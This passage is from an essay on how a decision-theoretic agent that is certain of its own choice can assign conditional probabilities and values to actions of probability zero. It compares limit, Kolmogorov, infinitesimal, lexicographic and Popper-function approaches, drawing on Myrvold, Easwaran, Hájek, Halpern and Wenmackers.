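Spohn, who denies that deliberating agents have probabilities for their options, uses limits in his work on games. His *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) introduces a kind of equilibrium intended to make cooperation rational in a single prisoner's dilemma. The definition uses conditional probabilities, so it can involve dividing by zero. Spohn solves this problem by taking limits, according to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), a later paper on the geometry of these equilibria.

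### Why the two bills give no trouble

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent takes either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. Suppose it is certain that it will take the 5. Every Pₙ still gives taking the 10 a positive probability, so the ratio formula gives the 10 a value of exactly 10 dollars, and the limit is also 10 dollars, however fast the probability shrinks. The agent therefore prefers the 10 and takes it, so it was wrong to be certain that it would take the 5. If it is instead certain that it will take the 10, the same calculation gives the 5 a value of 5 dollars, and the prediction is correct. Only the good solution remains, so the agent gets the full 10 dollars every time, whereas the exploring agent lost 2.5 cents per choice.

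This works because the action fixes the payoff. If all possibilities in which the agent takes A have the same utility, A has that utility under every fully mixed distribution, and so in every limit of such distributions.

The argument depends on which possibilities the agent considers. Suppose it also considers the possibility that it takes the 10 and gets nothing, and assigns this probability zero too. A fully mixed distribution must then give that possibility a positive probability. If Pₙ gives 1/n to taking the 10 and getting nothing, and 1/n² to taking the 10 and getting 10 dollars, the value of taking the 10 is 10/(n + 1), which approaches zero, so the agent would take the 5. Taylor avoids this in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* by representing the world as a program that computes the payoff from the agent's action, so only the action can vary.

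### When the payoff depends on something else

Now suppose the world is in one of two states, s1 or s2, and the agent doesn't know which. Action A pays 20 in s1 and 0 in s2. Action B pays 10 in both. The agent is certain that it will take B, so P(A) = 0.

Let a and b be positive numbers, and choose the fully mixed distributions so that, for large enough n:

Pₙ(A and s1) = a/n

Pₙ(A and s2) = b/n

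The remaining probability goes to B, divided between the two states in the same proportions as under P. As n grows, Pₙ converges to P whatever a and b are. But:

Pₙ(s1 given A) = (a/n) / (a/n + b/n) = a/(a + b)

The n cancels, so the limit is a/(a + b) and the value of A is 20a/(a + b). The agent's choice changes when that value passes 10, or equivalently when P(s1 given A) passes one half.

| a | b | P(s1 given A) | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred action |
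|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 5 | 10 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 15 | 10 | A |

Every row of the table starts from the same beliefs P, but varying a and b can give any conditional probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the probability of A and s1 is 1/n² and that of A and s2 is 1/n, the limit is 0, and swapping the two gives 1. P alone therefore doesn't determine the conditional probability, and the agent also needs a sequence.

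The rest of P doesn't supply the missing information. Suppose the agent gives s1 a probability of 3/4. If the state has nothing to do with the action, the probability of s1 given A should also be 3/4, and the agent should choose a = 3 and b = 1. But P doesn't determine whether the state has anything to do with the action. The usual test for independence is whether P(A and s1) = P(A) × P(s1), and when P(A) = 0 both sides are 0, even if the agent thinks A would be strong evidence for s2.

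The bad solution from the 5-and-10 problem can therefore recur. Suppose the state really is independent of the action, but the agent uses a = 1 and b = 3. The agent values A at 5, takes B, as it predicted it would, and never gets evidence that A would have yielded 15 on average.

*Two Notions of Best Response*, a post on how to define the best action under a joint distribution, gives an action of probability zero a lower and an upper bound on its expected utility instead of a single value. For A, the bounds are 0 and 20. An action is a best response if some vanishingly small change to the probabilities makes all the expected utilities well defined and leaves no other action with a higher one. Under this test, A and B are both best responses for an agent that is certain to take B. The test accurately describes which choices are permissible, but the agent still has to pick one.

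Being able to choose the sequence is an advantage over relying on mistakes. In the earlier example, the surgeon would make cut B only if her hand slipped, so her probability of success given cut B was 0.3. She can instead choose distributions in which the small probability of cut B belongs to cases where she makes it deliberately, with success and failure in the ratio 95 to 5. The limit is then 0.95, the number she needs. But to choose this sequence, she must already know how often a deliberate cut B succeeds. The limit definition lets her consistently include that knowledge, but she can't derive the knowledge from her certainty that she will make cut A.

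### Kolmogorov's alternative

Andrey Kolmogorov, whose axioms are the standard basis of probability theory, dealt with conditions of probability zero differently, by defining conditional probability relative to a partition. A partition is a set of propositions exactly one of which is true. For example, the possible values of an unknown quantity form a partition because the quantity has exactly one value.

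Kolmogorov's conditional probability of X is a function g that assigns a number to each cell of the partition. It has to give the right totals when averaged. For every event G made up of whole cells (and to which P assigns a probability):

P(X and G) = the integral of g over G, weighted by P

If a single cell has positive probability, this gives P(X and cell) = g(cell) × P(cell), which is the ratio formula again. Kolmogorov's conditional expectation works the same way for quantities such as utility. It assigns a number to each cell, and the probability-weighted total of these numbers over any G must equal that of the utility.

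Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, gives an example adapted from Thomas Bayes. Someone throws a ball onto a square table with sides of length 1, equally likely to land anywhere, and then throws a second ball in the same way. Given that the first ball landed at distance x from the left edge, the second lands to its left with probability x. Each exact value of x has probability zero, so the ratio formula doesn't apply, but integrating g(x) = x gives the right probabilities. For example, the probability that the first ball lands in the left half of the table and the second lands to the left of the first is the integral of x from 0 to 1/2, or 1/8.

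The function g is unique only up to events of probability zero. If we change g(0.3) from 0.3 to 0.9, every integral stays the same, so the new function also satisfies Kolmogorov's condition. Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities* that one can change the values on any collection of cells whose total probability is zero. This hardly matters in the example with the table. No prediction depends on the change, and if we also require g to be continuous, the values at neighbouring points determine that g(0.3) is 0.3.

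Neither consideration helps the agent choosing between A and B. The partition consists of its two actions, and Kolmogorov's condition for A is P(s1 and A) = g(A) × P(A), or 0 = g(A) × 0, which any value of g(A) satisfies. The function is therefore unique except on A, where the agent needs it. Continuity can't supply a value either, because there are no actions near A from which to take a limit. Adding more actions would not change this. If an agent can bid any amount in an auction and is certain that it will bid exactly 40 dollars, all other bids together have probability zero, so Kolmogorov's condition doesn't constrain g on any of them.

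### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

A well-known paradox about the sphere shows the same dependence on a sequence in a continuous setting. Someone picks a point uniformly at random from the surface of a spherical earth. What is the probability that the point is closer to the equator than to a pole, given that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles?

Half of the circle's length is closer to the equator than to a pole, which suggests a probability of 1/2. But the part of the earth's surface that is closer to the equator, between 45 degrees south and 45 degrees north, is 1/√2 of the total, or about 0.707. Every point is on some meridian, and the meridians are all alike, which suggests a probability of 0.707 for each of them.

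The great circle has no area, so the ratio formula gives 0/0. We can replace the circle with a thin region around it, use the ratio formula, and let the region shrink.

- Suppose the region contains every point whose longitude is within a small angle of the circle. It consists of wedges, like the segments of an orange, that are widest at the equator and narrow to nothing at the poles. However thin the wedges are, 0.707 of their area is closer to the equator, so the limit is 0.707.
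- Suppose instead that the region contains every point within a small distance of the circle. It is a band of the same width all the way round. As the band narrows, the share of its area that is closer to the equator approaches 1/2.

The answer here depends on how the shrinking area is divided between the regions near the equator and near the poles, just as the answer in the A/B example depended on how the shrinking probability was divided between s1 and s2. The wedges correspond to a ratio of a to b of about 0.707 to 0.293, and the band to 1 to 1. The one difference is that on the sphere the condition shrinks while the distribution stays fixed, whereas in the A/B example the distribution changes while the condition stays fixed.

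Kolmogorov concluded that it makes no sense to condition on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero. One has to treat the circle as a member of a partition. If the partition consists of the meridians, the average of the conditional probabilities must be 0.707, so they can't all be 1/2. If it consists of circles parallel to the one through Greenwich, continuity gives 1/2 for that circle. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the term "great circle" was ambiguous until one specified a limiting operation. Myrvold finds this confused. He says there is only one circle, but many sequences of regions can shrink to it, and the probability conditional on the circle depends on the sequence.

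Easwaran accepts that a conditional probability depends on a partition, and thinks every real application provides one. He supports this with a finite example. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and each pair is equally likely. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. If prisoner 3 conditions on "prisoner 1 will be executed", his chance of survival rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But the guard's possible answers form a partition, while "prisoner 1 will be executed" and "prisoner 2 will be executed" don't, because both can be true. If prisoner 3 conditions on the guard's answer instead, his chance stays at 1/3, provided the guard is equally likely to name either prisoner when both will die.

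Easwaran proposes that the partition for decisions is the set of available actions. This seems right, and it removes the kind of ambiguity that arises on the sphere, where the same circle belongs to several partitions. But fixing the partition still doesn't determine probabilities conditional on action A.

### Whether to leave these probabilities undefined

Myrvold argues that probabilities conditional on events of probability zero are mostly "more trouble than they are worth", and he thinks people overestimate how clear they are. Suppose someone picks a number X between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and we learn that X is either 1/4 or 3/4. The obvious probability for 1/4 is then 1/2, and comparing small intervals of equal width around the two numbers gives the same result. Now let Y be the square root of X, so that Y is either 1/2 or about 0.866. Larger values of Y are more likely,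 so a small interval around 0.866 has about 1.73 times the probability of an equally wide one around 1/2. Comparing these intervals gives Y = 1/2 a probability of about 0.37, although it is the same event as X = 1/4, which got 1/2 before.

One can try to remove the ambiguity by requiring conditional probabilities to respect the symmetries of the problem, but these symmetries may conflict. Myrvold takes an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr, in which a fair coin is tossed every day, through an infinite past and an infinite future. The tosses are independent, which suggests that the probability of heads today, given heads on every past day, is 1/2. But nothing distinguishes today from tomorrow, so the probabilities should also stay the same if we move every statement forward by a day.

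Dorr shows that these requirements are incompatible. Let h be the probability of heads today given heads on every past day, and k the probability of heads today given heads on every future day. Let the odds of "heads on every past day" against "heads on every future day" be x to y, with both positive. Consider two comparisons:

- "Heads on every past day" against "heads today and on every future day" has odds of x to ky.
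- "Heads today and on every past day" against "heads on every future day" has odds of hx to y.

The second comparison is the first one moved forward by a day, so the odds must be equal. This requires hk = 1, and since neither h nor k can exceed 1, both are 1. Dorr accepts this result and gives up independence. Myrvold instead constructs a limit that preserves independence, by considering only the tosses within n days of today and letting n grow. In the first comparison, the all-heads past then has a probability of 2/3. Tomorrow the description of the first comparison will apply to the second, where the corresponding probability is 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the coin. Myrvold would rather leave these probabilities undefined and keep both symmetries.

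He also argues that science doesn't need them. We can describe the two balls on the table completely by giving the probability that the first lands in any given interval and the second lands to its left. Two descriptions that differ only in what they assign to conditions of total probability zero make the same predictions, and he counts them as the same theory.

This is convincing for an observer who wants to predict events or learn from them, because probability-zero conditions don't affect any average. But an EDT agent can't compare A with B unless A has a value, and if we leave A out of the comparison, we again get the agent that takes 1 dollar instead of 100.

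Easwaran lists decision theory among the main uses of conditional probability, and says that it needs probabilities for every state given every possible action. But when he discusses conditions that are already ruled out, such as a coin having landed tails when it is known to have landed heads, he says that probabilities conditional on acts that weren't done are irrelevant to decision theory. He notes that Adam Brandenburger argues that game theory sometimes needs probabilities conditional on actions that rationality rules out, but Easwaran doesn't think such actions are ruled out with certainty.

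An agent that can predict its own choice falls between these cases. It is certain that it won't take A, but it has not yet acted, and its only reason for not taking A may be that A is worth less than B. Dismissing A's value as irrelevant because the agent won't take A would then be circular. For such an agent, leaving the conditional probability undefined is worse than having to specify it.

Myrvold asks anyone who uses such probabilities to state how they construct them. This is easy for the two bills, because the action fixes the payoff and so every sequence gives the same values. For A and B, the agent or its designer has to supply the ratio of a to b, and needs a reason for it beyond the agent's unconditional beliefs.

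## Conditional probability with infinitesimals

Under the limit definition, the agent calculates the value of a zero-probability action using a sequence of distributions in which the action's probability shrinks. The infinitesimal definition uses a single distribution, in which the action's probability is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The agent can divide by that probability in the usual way, but the definition requires numbers that are not on the real number line.

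### One infinitesimal added to the real numbers

A number is infinitesimal if its size is less than 1/n for every positive integer n. Zero is the only infinitesimal real number. Leibniz based his version of calculus on infinitesimals in the seventeenth century, but mathematicians long suspected that the idea was inconsistent. They replaced it with limits in the nineteenth century. In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Wenmackers credits Abraham Robinson with giving infinitesimals a consistent foundation in the 1960s.

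R(ε) is the smallest number system that contains the real numbers and a nonzero infinitesimal. To build it, we add to the reals a number ε that is positive but less than every positive real number, along with everything we can get from ε and the reals by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. (This ε is a fixed infinitesimal, not the small real probability with which an exploring agent acts at random.) The following examples show how the numbers compare.

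- 3 + 2ε is greater than 3 but less than 3.0001, or any other real number above 3.
- ε² is infinitely smaller than ε, so 5ε − 1000ε² is positive.
- 1/ε is greater than every real number.

If a number x in R(ε) lies between two real numbers, exactly one real number is infinitely close to it. This real number is the standard part of x, written st(x). For example, st(3 + 2ε) = 3, st(ε) = 0 and st((1 + ε)/(2 − ε)) = 1/2. An infinite number such as 1/ε has no standard part.

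### The hyperreal numbers

Ordinary arithmetic works in R(ε), but R(ε) doesn't have every property of the real numbers. For instance, every positive real number has a square root, but ε has none in R(ε). The hyperreal numbers are a larger system without such gaps.

We can build hyperreals from infinite sequences of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … stands for the real number 5, and we add and multiply sequences term by term. The product of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … is then 0, 0, 0, …, even though neither factor is. For division to work, a product can be zero only when one of its factors is zero, so one of these two sequences has to count as zero.

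A free ultrafilter settles which one. It is a collection of sets of positions in the sequence, which we call the large sets, and it must satisfy four conditions:

- For every set of positions, either the set or its complement is large, but not both.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- No finite set is large.

Two sequences stand for the same hyperreal number if they agree on a large set of positions, and one number is less than another if its terms are smaller on a large set. If the odd positions form a large set, 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, … equals 0. If the even positions do, the values are swapped. Calling a set large only if it leaves out finitely many positions would avoid this choice, but then neither the odd nor the even positions would be large, and 1, 0, 1, 0, … would not be equal to, greater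 than, or less than 0.

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is a positive infinitesimal because all its terms are positive and, for any positive real number r, all but finitely many of them are below r. Its square, 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, is infinitely smaller, and its reciprocal, 1, 2, 3, …, is infinite. As Wenmackers explains, one standard construction of the real numbers treats all sequences that converge to zero as the same number, while the hyperreals distinguish them by how fast they converge.

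By the transfer principle, a first-order statement is true of the real numbers exactly when the corresponding statement is true of the hyperreals. A first-order statement can generalise about numbers but not about sets of numbers. "Every positive number has a square root" is first-order, so positive infinitesimals have square roots among the hyperreals. "Every non-empty set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound" is not first-order, and it is false of the hyperreals because the set of infinitesimals has upper bounds but no least one. Suppose b were the least upper bound. If b is infinitesimal, 2b is a larger infinitesimal, so b isn't an upper bound. If b isn't infinitesimal, b/2 is a smaller upper bound.

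Every finite hyperreal has a standard part, as in R(ε). If a sequence of real numbers converges, the standard part of the hyperreal it represents is the sequence's limit.

### The infinitesimal definition

Suppose again that there are finitely many possibilities and that P is the agent's probability distribution over them. Let P* be a second distribution, which gives every possibility w a positive number from R(ε) or the hyperreals. These numbers add up to 1, and each P*(w) is infinitely close to P(w). Then:

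P(X given A) = st( P*(X and A) / P*(A) )

The agent must divide before it takes the standard part. If it took the standard parts first, it would get 0/0 again whenever P(A) = 0. If P(A) is positive, the order doesn't matter, and the result agrees with the ratio formula.

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that is certain to take the 5 can set P*(take the 10) = ε. The value of taking the 10 is then 10ε/ε = 10 dollars, so the agent takes the 10 after all. Even if the agent actually explored with probability ε, it would lose only 2.5ε dollars per choice on average, which is less than any positive real amount.

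The infinitesimal definition also gives the same results as the limit definition in the example where action A pays 20 in state s1 and 0 in s2, action B pays 10 in both, and the agent is certain that it will take B. Let:

P*(A and s1) = aε

P*(A and s2) = bε

where a and b are positive real numbers and the remaining probability goes to B. Then:

P(s1 given A) = st( aε / (aε + bε) ) = a/(a + b)

P* is infinitely close to P whatever a and b are, so the agent's unconditional beliefs still don't determine the answer. The agent has to choose infinitesimals, just as it had to choose a sequence under the limit definition.

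Unlike P, however, P* can represent whether the agent considers the state independent of its action. The usual test for independence reduces to 0 = 0 under P, but it can hold or fail under P*. If P*(s1) = 3/4, independence requires aε = (a + b)ε × 3/4, so a must be three times b. An agent that believes the state is independent can record this in P* and get the right value for A.

Taking the standard part discards some information. Suppose P*(A and s1) = ε + ε² and P*(A and s2) = ε. Then A is worth 20(1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which exceeds 10 by about 5ε, but rounding to the standard part makes it exactly 10, so A ties with B. An agent could break the tie by keeping the infinitesimal difference.

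### Lexicographic probability systems

In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) developed a theory of choice that keeps such differences without using infinitesimal numbers. They wanted to correct two faults in standard expected utility theory, which leaves conditional probabilities undefined when the condition has probability zero and permits weakly dominated acts, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. For example, suppose there are two possible states, s1 and s2, and an agent is certain that the state is s1. One act gives a utility of 10 in both states, and another gives 10 in s1 and 0 in s2. Both have an expected utility of 10, so standard theory permits either, although the second is never better than the first and is worse in s2.

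A lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of ordinary probability distributions μ0, μ1, μ2 and so on. The first contains the agent's main beliefs, and each later one matters only when acts tie under all the earlier ones. An act's expected utility is also a list, with one entry for each distribution, and the agent compares two acts at the first entry where their lists differ. If μ0 gives s1 probability 1 and μ1 gives s2 probability 1, the two acts have expected utilities (10, 10) and (10, 0), so the agent picks the first act.

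To condition on an event, the agent removes every distribution that gives the event probability zero and applies the ratio formula to each of the others. The first remaining distribution gives the agent's main conditional beliefs.

Suppose we add an action C that pays 30 in s1 and 5 in s2 to the choice between A and B. The agent is certain that it will take B, and considers C infinitely less likely than A:

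| | A and s1 | A and s2 | B and s1 | B and s2 | C and s1 | C and s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| μ1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| μ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Conditioning on A leaves only μ1, so s1 has probability 0.4 and A is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. Conditioning on C leaves only μ2, so C is worth 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5. B is worth 10, so the agent takes it, as it expected. If the agent conditions on "A or C", both μ1 and μ2 remain, but μ1 comes first, so the agent is certain of A.

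We can write the same beliefs with an infinitesimal, as Halpern (2018) shows in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*:

P* = (1 − ε − ε²)μ0 + εμ1 + ε²μ2

"A and s1" then has probability 0.4ε, and "C and s1" has probability 0.1ε². Halpern proves that with finitely many possibilities the agent never needs more distributions than there are possibilities, so a computer could easily store the whole system.

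The distributions in a list may overlap. In one of Halpern's examples, μ0 gives two states probability 1/2 each and μ1 gives the first state probability 1. The agent then prefers a bet that pays 1 in the first state to one that pays 1 in the second, but prefers the second bet if it pays even slightly more. The first state is more likely than the second, but by less than any positive real number.

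The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested that when an agent learns something, it could reduce the probabilities of the possibilities it has ruled out to a smaller order of infinitesimal instead of to zero, so that it could recover them later. Skyrms found this simple in theory but impractical. Wenmackers suspects this judgment was too harsh, because the proposal amounts to using lexicographic probabilities.

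### Which infinitesimals to use

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a worry about infinitesimal probabilities while discussing laws of nature. On one account, how good a system of laws is depends partly on its fit, which is the probability it gives to the actual history of the world. If every candidate system gives that history probability zero, we can't compare their fit. Replacing the zeros with infinitesimals would let us rank the systems, but Elga showed that we can choose the infinitesimals to give a system any infinitesimal degree of fit we like, without changing its ordinary probabilities by more than an infinitesimal. The degree of fit then doesn't measure how well the laws match the history.

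Elga's example involves an infinite space, but the same thing happens with two actions and two states, because the agent can choose a and b to give A any value between 0 and 20. The mathematician Frederik Herzberg replied to Elga that people who work with infinitesimals construct a particular approximation to a real-valued distribution and judge it partly by whether it leads to further results, rather than treating every approximation as equally good. This seems the right way to answer the worry in finite cases too. An agent that sets a = 3 and b = 1 because it thinks the state is independent of its action has a reason for its choice, but it would need the same belief about the world to choose a sequence of distributions.

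Another objection is that infinitesimals are too precise to represent anyone's beliefs. According to Wenmackers, Easwaran argues that the hyperreals have more structure than degrees of belief. It is hard to say what would make it true that an agent's probability for A was 4ε and not 7ε. Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, grant that one might consider this much detail unnecessary. In a finite problem, however, most of the detail makes no difference, since replacing ε with 7ε or ε² throughout P* leaves every conditional probability the same. The agent needs only the ratios among probabilities of the same order and the ranking of the orders, which is roughly what a lexicographic system records.

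Infinitesimals also cause problems when utilities can be infinite. Suppose an agent that takes A has an infinitesimal probability ε of getting a reward worth 1/ε. This contributes ε × 1/ε = 1 to the value of A, but the infinitesimal definition rounds the probability to zero first and loses the contribution. Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite, raises the same issue for someone who gives God's existence an infinitesimal probability. Wenmackers concludes that decision theory with infinitesimal probabilities needs to allow infinite and infinitesimal utilities too. If all utilities are real numbers and there are finitely many outcomes, rounding changes an expected utility by at most an infinitesimal.

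### Whether the choice of number system matters

There is no single system of hyperreal numbers. The construction depends on a free ultrafilter, and there are uncountably many of these. The usual axioms of set theory imply that free ultrafilters exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example. Alan Hájek objects that a theory of probability should specify its range of values from the start, rather than just promise some suitable system with infinitesimals.

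This objection doesn't affect an agent with finitely many actions and outcomes, because it can use R(ε), which is explicit and requires no ultrafilter. The agent only needs to add, multiply and divide, and a program can do this exactly by storing the coefficients of each power of ε. Halpern notes that in finite spaces one can restrict all such probabilities to R(ε) without loss of generality. The hyperreals' main advantage is the transfer principle, which an agent comparing a few actions doesn't need.

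Ordinary limits also stop working in R(ε). The sequence 1/n doesn't tend to zero as it does in the real numbers, because it never gets within ε of zero. Halpern gives the example of the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, whose limit we would expect to be 1. In R(ε), 1 isn't even its least upper bound, because 1 − ε is also greater than every term. In fact, the sequence has no least upper bound. An agent who gives infinitely many outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on therefore can't add them up to 1 in the usual way.

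Limits are more of a problem in the hyperreals. In R(ε) the sequence ε, ε², ε³, … tends to zero, but among hyperreals built from sequences, an infinite sequence converges only if its terms are all the same from some point on. Halpern avoids this problem with a different definition of limit, which takes the limit of the coefficient of each power of ε separately, so that 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … converges to 1 again. Mathematicians who use hyperreals to prove theorems about real numbers usually don't need limits of hyperreals, because they use hyperreals in place of limits.

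Some philosophers prefer the surreal numbers, invented by John Conway, which include a copy of every system of hyperreals. Hájek favours them for problems like Pascal's wager because they are ingenious and easy to use. They are convenient for arithmetic but even less suitable than the hyperreals for limits. If a set of surreal numbers has no largest member, it has no least upper bound, because another surreal number always lies between the set and any proposed bound.

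Conway's method of defining new numbers, which picks the simplest number in a gap, is not a reliable substitute for limits. The sums 1, 2, 5/2, 8/3, … approach e, about 2.718, in the real numbers, but the simplest surreal number greater than all of them is 3. Integration is also hard to define for surreal numbers, and expected utility requires integration when outcomes vary continuously.

With finitely many outcomes, expected utility is a finite sum, so the agent needs no limits or integrals. Surreal numbers would then give correct answers, but so would R(ε).

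### Regularity and infinite spaces

The infinitesimal definition requires every available action to have positive probability under P*. Philosophers call the general requirement that every possible event have positive probability regularity. One reason for it is that probabilities should distinguish what is possible from what is impossible. Abner Shimony added an argument from betting in 1955. An agent that gives a possible event probability zero will regard as fair a bet that it might lose but can't win, such as one that loses 10 dollars if the event happens and pays nothing if it doesn't.

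With finitely many possibilities, any fully mixed distribution satisfies regularity, and infinitesimals are needed only if the agent must also be certain, to within an infinitesimal, of what it will do. But suppose a lottery has one ticket for every whole number, all equally likely. If each ticket had a positive real probability r, any collection of more than 1/r tickets would have a total probability above 1. Critics doubt that infinitesimals secure regularity, though they seem the obvious solution.

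Timothy Williamson argues that a fair coin tossed infinitely many times has probability zero of landing heads every time, even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss is independent of the rest, so x = y/2. But both events are infinite sequences of heads, and Williamson thinks it shouldn't matter when the sequence starts, so x = y. Then x = x/2, so x must be zero. It can't be a positive infinitesimal, because half of a positive infinitesimal is a smaller number.

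Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Wenmackers reject the claim that x = y. If every toss lands heads, then every toss from the second onwards does too, but the converse is false. The first event is therefore a proper subset of the second, so regularity makes it less probable. Ruth Weintraub also thinks that Williamson's argument relies on an assumption incompatible with infinitesimal probabilities, though Matthew Parker has argued that these replies fail. Regularity and Williamson's symmetry principle can't both hold, and neither side can rely on its own principle to refute the other. Symmetry conflicts with independence in a similar way in Dorr's example of a coin tossed every day, past and future.

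Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers have a theory called non-Archimedean probability, which guarantees regularity. Brickhill and Horsten explain how it works. For each finite set of tickets in the lottery, we calculate what share of the set belongs to the event. This gives one real number for each finite set, whereas the earlier construction of the hyperreals had one for each position in a sequence. An ultrafilter on the finite sets then turns these shares into a single number, the probability of the event. The ultrafilter must be "fine", which means that for each ticket, the finite sets containing it form a large collection.

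Ticket 7 then has a positive probability, because its share is positive in every finite set that contains it. This probability is infinitesimal because, for any n, the finite sets that contain all of tickets 1 to n form a large collection, and ticket 7's share in each of them is at most 1/n.

Some probabilities depend on the choice of ultrafilter. If α is the infinite number of tickets, any six tickets together have probability 6/α under every ultrafilter, but the even-numbered tickets have probability 1/2 under some and (1 − 1/α)/2 under others. These values differ only by an infinitesimal, but Wenmackers notes that for some sets of tickets the probability can be anything from an infinitesimal to almost 1, depending on the ultrafilter. The lack of uniqueness is therefore a real drawback in infinite problems, although it is harmless in finite ones.

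Hájek tries to defeat regularity again by making the space larger. He imagines a spinner that can stop at any hyperreal number from 0 up to 1, and argues that hyperreal probabilities from the same system can't be regular for it. If a defender of regularity moves to a larger system, Hájek can use that system to build a larger spinner. Pruss proved more generally that for any fixed set of probability values, there is some space on which regularity fails. Non-Archimedean probability is compatible with this result because its values are chosen after the space, and every space has a suitable set of values. That seems to be enough for decision theory, where the agent's options are known before anyone has to assign them probabilities.

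Pruss has another objection, based on an example by Lester Dubins, that is harder to dismiss. A fair coin decides which of two machines will produce a whole number. Machine F is equally likely to produce any number, so each has probability 1/α. Machine G produces the number n with probability 1/2ⁿ, to within an infinitesimal. Whatever number comes up:

P(machine F given n) = (1/α) / (1/α + 1/2ⁿ)

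This is infinitesimal for every ordinary whole number n. The agent currently gives machine F a probability of 1/2, but it knows it will be almost certain of machine G once it sees the number.

Such an agent also violates Good's theorem, according to which free information never lowers the expected value of a rational choice. Suppose it can have either 40 dollars or a ticket that pays 100 dollars if machine F produced the number. If it chooses now, it takes the ticket, which it values at 50 dollars. If it looks at the number first, it will take the 40 dollars whatever it sees, so it now expects looking to cost it 10 dollars.

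Nicholas DiBella replies that the difficulty doesn't count against infinitesimal theories, because it arises for any ranking of events by likelihood in which some are infinitely less likely than others, even before anyone assigns them numbers. The problem is still just as serious for an agent that has to decide whether to look. It can't arise with finitely many possible observations, because the agent's current probability for machine F must then be a weighted average of the probabilities it would have after each observation.

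## How the definitions relate and where they differ

The limit and infinitesimal definitions both start from distributions that give every possibility a positive probability, then calculate conditional probabilities by division. A third approach instead takes the probability of X given A as basic, and defines the ordinary probability of X as its probability given something that must be true. An agent can then have a probability for s1 given A even if it gives A probability zero.

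### Hájek's case against the ratio formula

Textbooks often call P(X and A) / P(A) the definition of conditional probability. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) objects that people talked about how likely one thing was given another long before anyone wrote down the formula. The formula is therefore an attempt to analyse a familiar idea, and it can be wrong.

He tests it against a claim he finds self-evident, that any possible proposition has probability 1 given itself. Suppose someone learns that a die landed odd, and so gives probability 0 to it having landed even. The probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, should still be 1, but the formula gives 0/0. Anyone who updates beliefs by conditioning on evidence can end up giving probability 0 to something possible, so replying that rational people never do this would make ordinary updating irrational.

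Probabilities of zero are also hard to avoid. Suppose a dart lands somewhere on a line, and for each point take the proposition that the dart lands there. At most two of these propositions can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n, so all the propositions with positive real probability would fit in a single numbered list. A line has too many points for such a list, so all but countably many of the propositions must have probability zero, an infinitesimal probability, or no probability at all. Hájek adds a fourth case, in which an agent's probabilities are vague, and finds problems with the ratio formula in all four.

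One of Hájek's examples against the ratio formula does not involve infinities. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2. Yet someone who has never heard of Joe may assign no probability to his tossing the coin, or to his tossing it and getting heads. Hájek points out that quantum mechanics likewise gives the probability that a particle is spin-up given that someone measures its spin, but not the probability that someone will measure it. A defender of the formula might say that we can know a ratio without knowing its terms, as when two children balance on a seesaw and so must weigh the same. Hájek answers that the children do have weights, whereas a person with no opinion about Joe has no probabilities from which to form the ratio.

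Hájek rejects the ratio formula only as an analysis of conditional probability, and still accepts it as a constraint. He accepts a comparison with the theorem that the probabilities of "X and Y" and "X and not Y" add up to the probability of X. Nobody rejects that theorem, even though someone can have a probability for X without having the other two. It constrains the three probabilities when they all exist, but it isn't an analysis of P(X). Similarly, if P(X and A) and P(A) both exist and P(A) is positive, the probability of X given A must equal their ratio. Otherwise the formula imposes no constraint.

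Hájek also raises two objections to using limits. If a sequence of strips shrinks to the equator but the strips are fatter in the west than in the east, the limit gives the wrong probability for landing in the western hemisphere. Limits of this kind also can't help with the die, where there is no region to shrink. The second objection doesn't apply to a limit of distributions, since the probability of "even" can shrink while the event stays the same. The first still applies, as the earlier example with actions A and B shows. Different sequences gave s1 different probabilities given A, so the agent had to know which answer it wanted before choosing a sequence. This is less mysterious if some conditional probabilities are basic opinions, as Hájek thinks, because the agent then already has an opinion about s1 given A and picks a sequence that matches it.

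### Axioms for conditional probability

Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti were the first to work out formally what it means to take conditional probability as basic. Halpern uses three axioms, which he credits essentially to Alfréd Rényi:

- CP1: P(U given U) = 1.
- CP2: if V and W can't both be true, P(V or W given U) = P(V given U) + P(W given U).
- CP3: if V entails X and X entails U, P(V given U) = P(V given X) × P(X given U).

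CP1 is Hájek's self-evident claim. By CP2, the probabilities of incompatible events add up under any condition, just as unconditional probabilities do. CP3 lets one narrow a condition in stages. For example, a red card is the queen of hearts with probability 1/26, which is the probability that a red card is a heart (1/2) times the probability that a heart is the queen (1/13).

The axioms apply to a set of permitted conditions. For a Popper function, if this set contains U, it must also contain every event that U entails, and "U and V" for every V that has positive probability given U.

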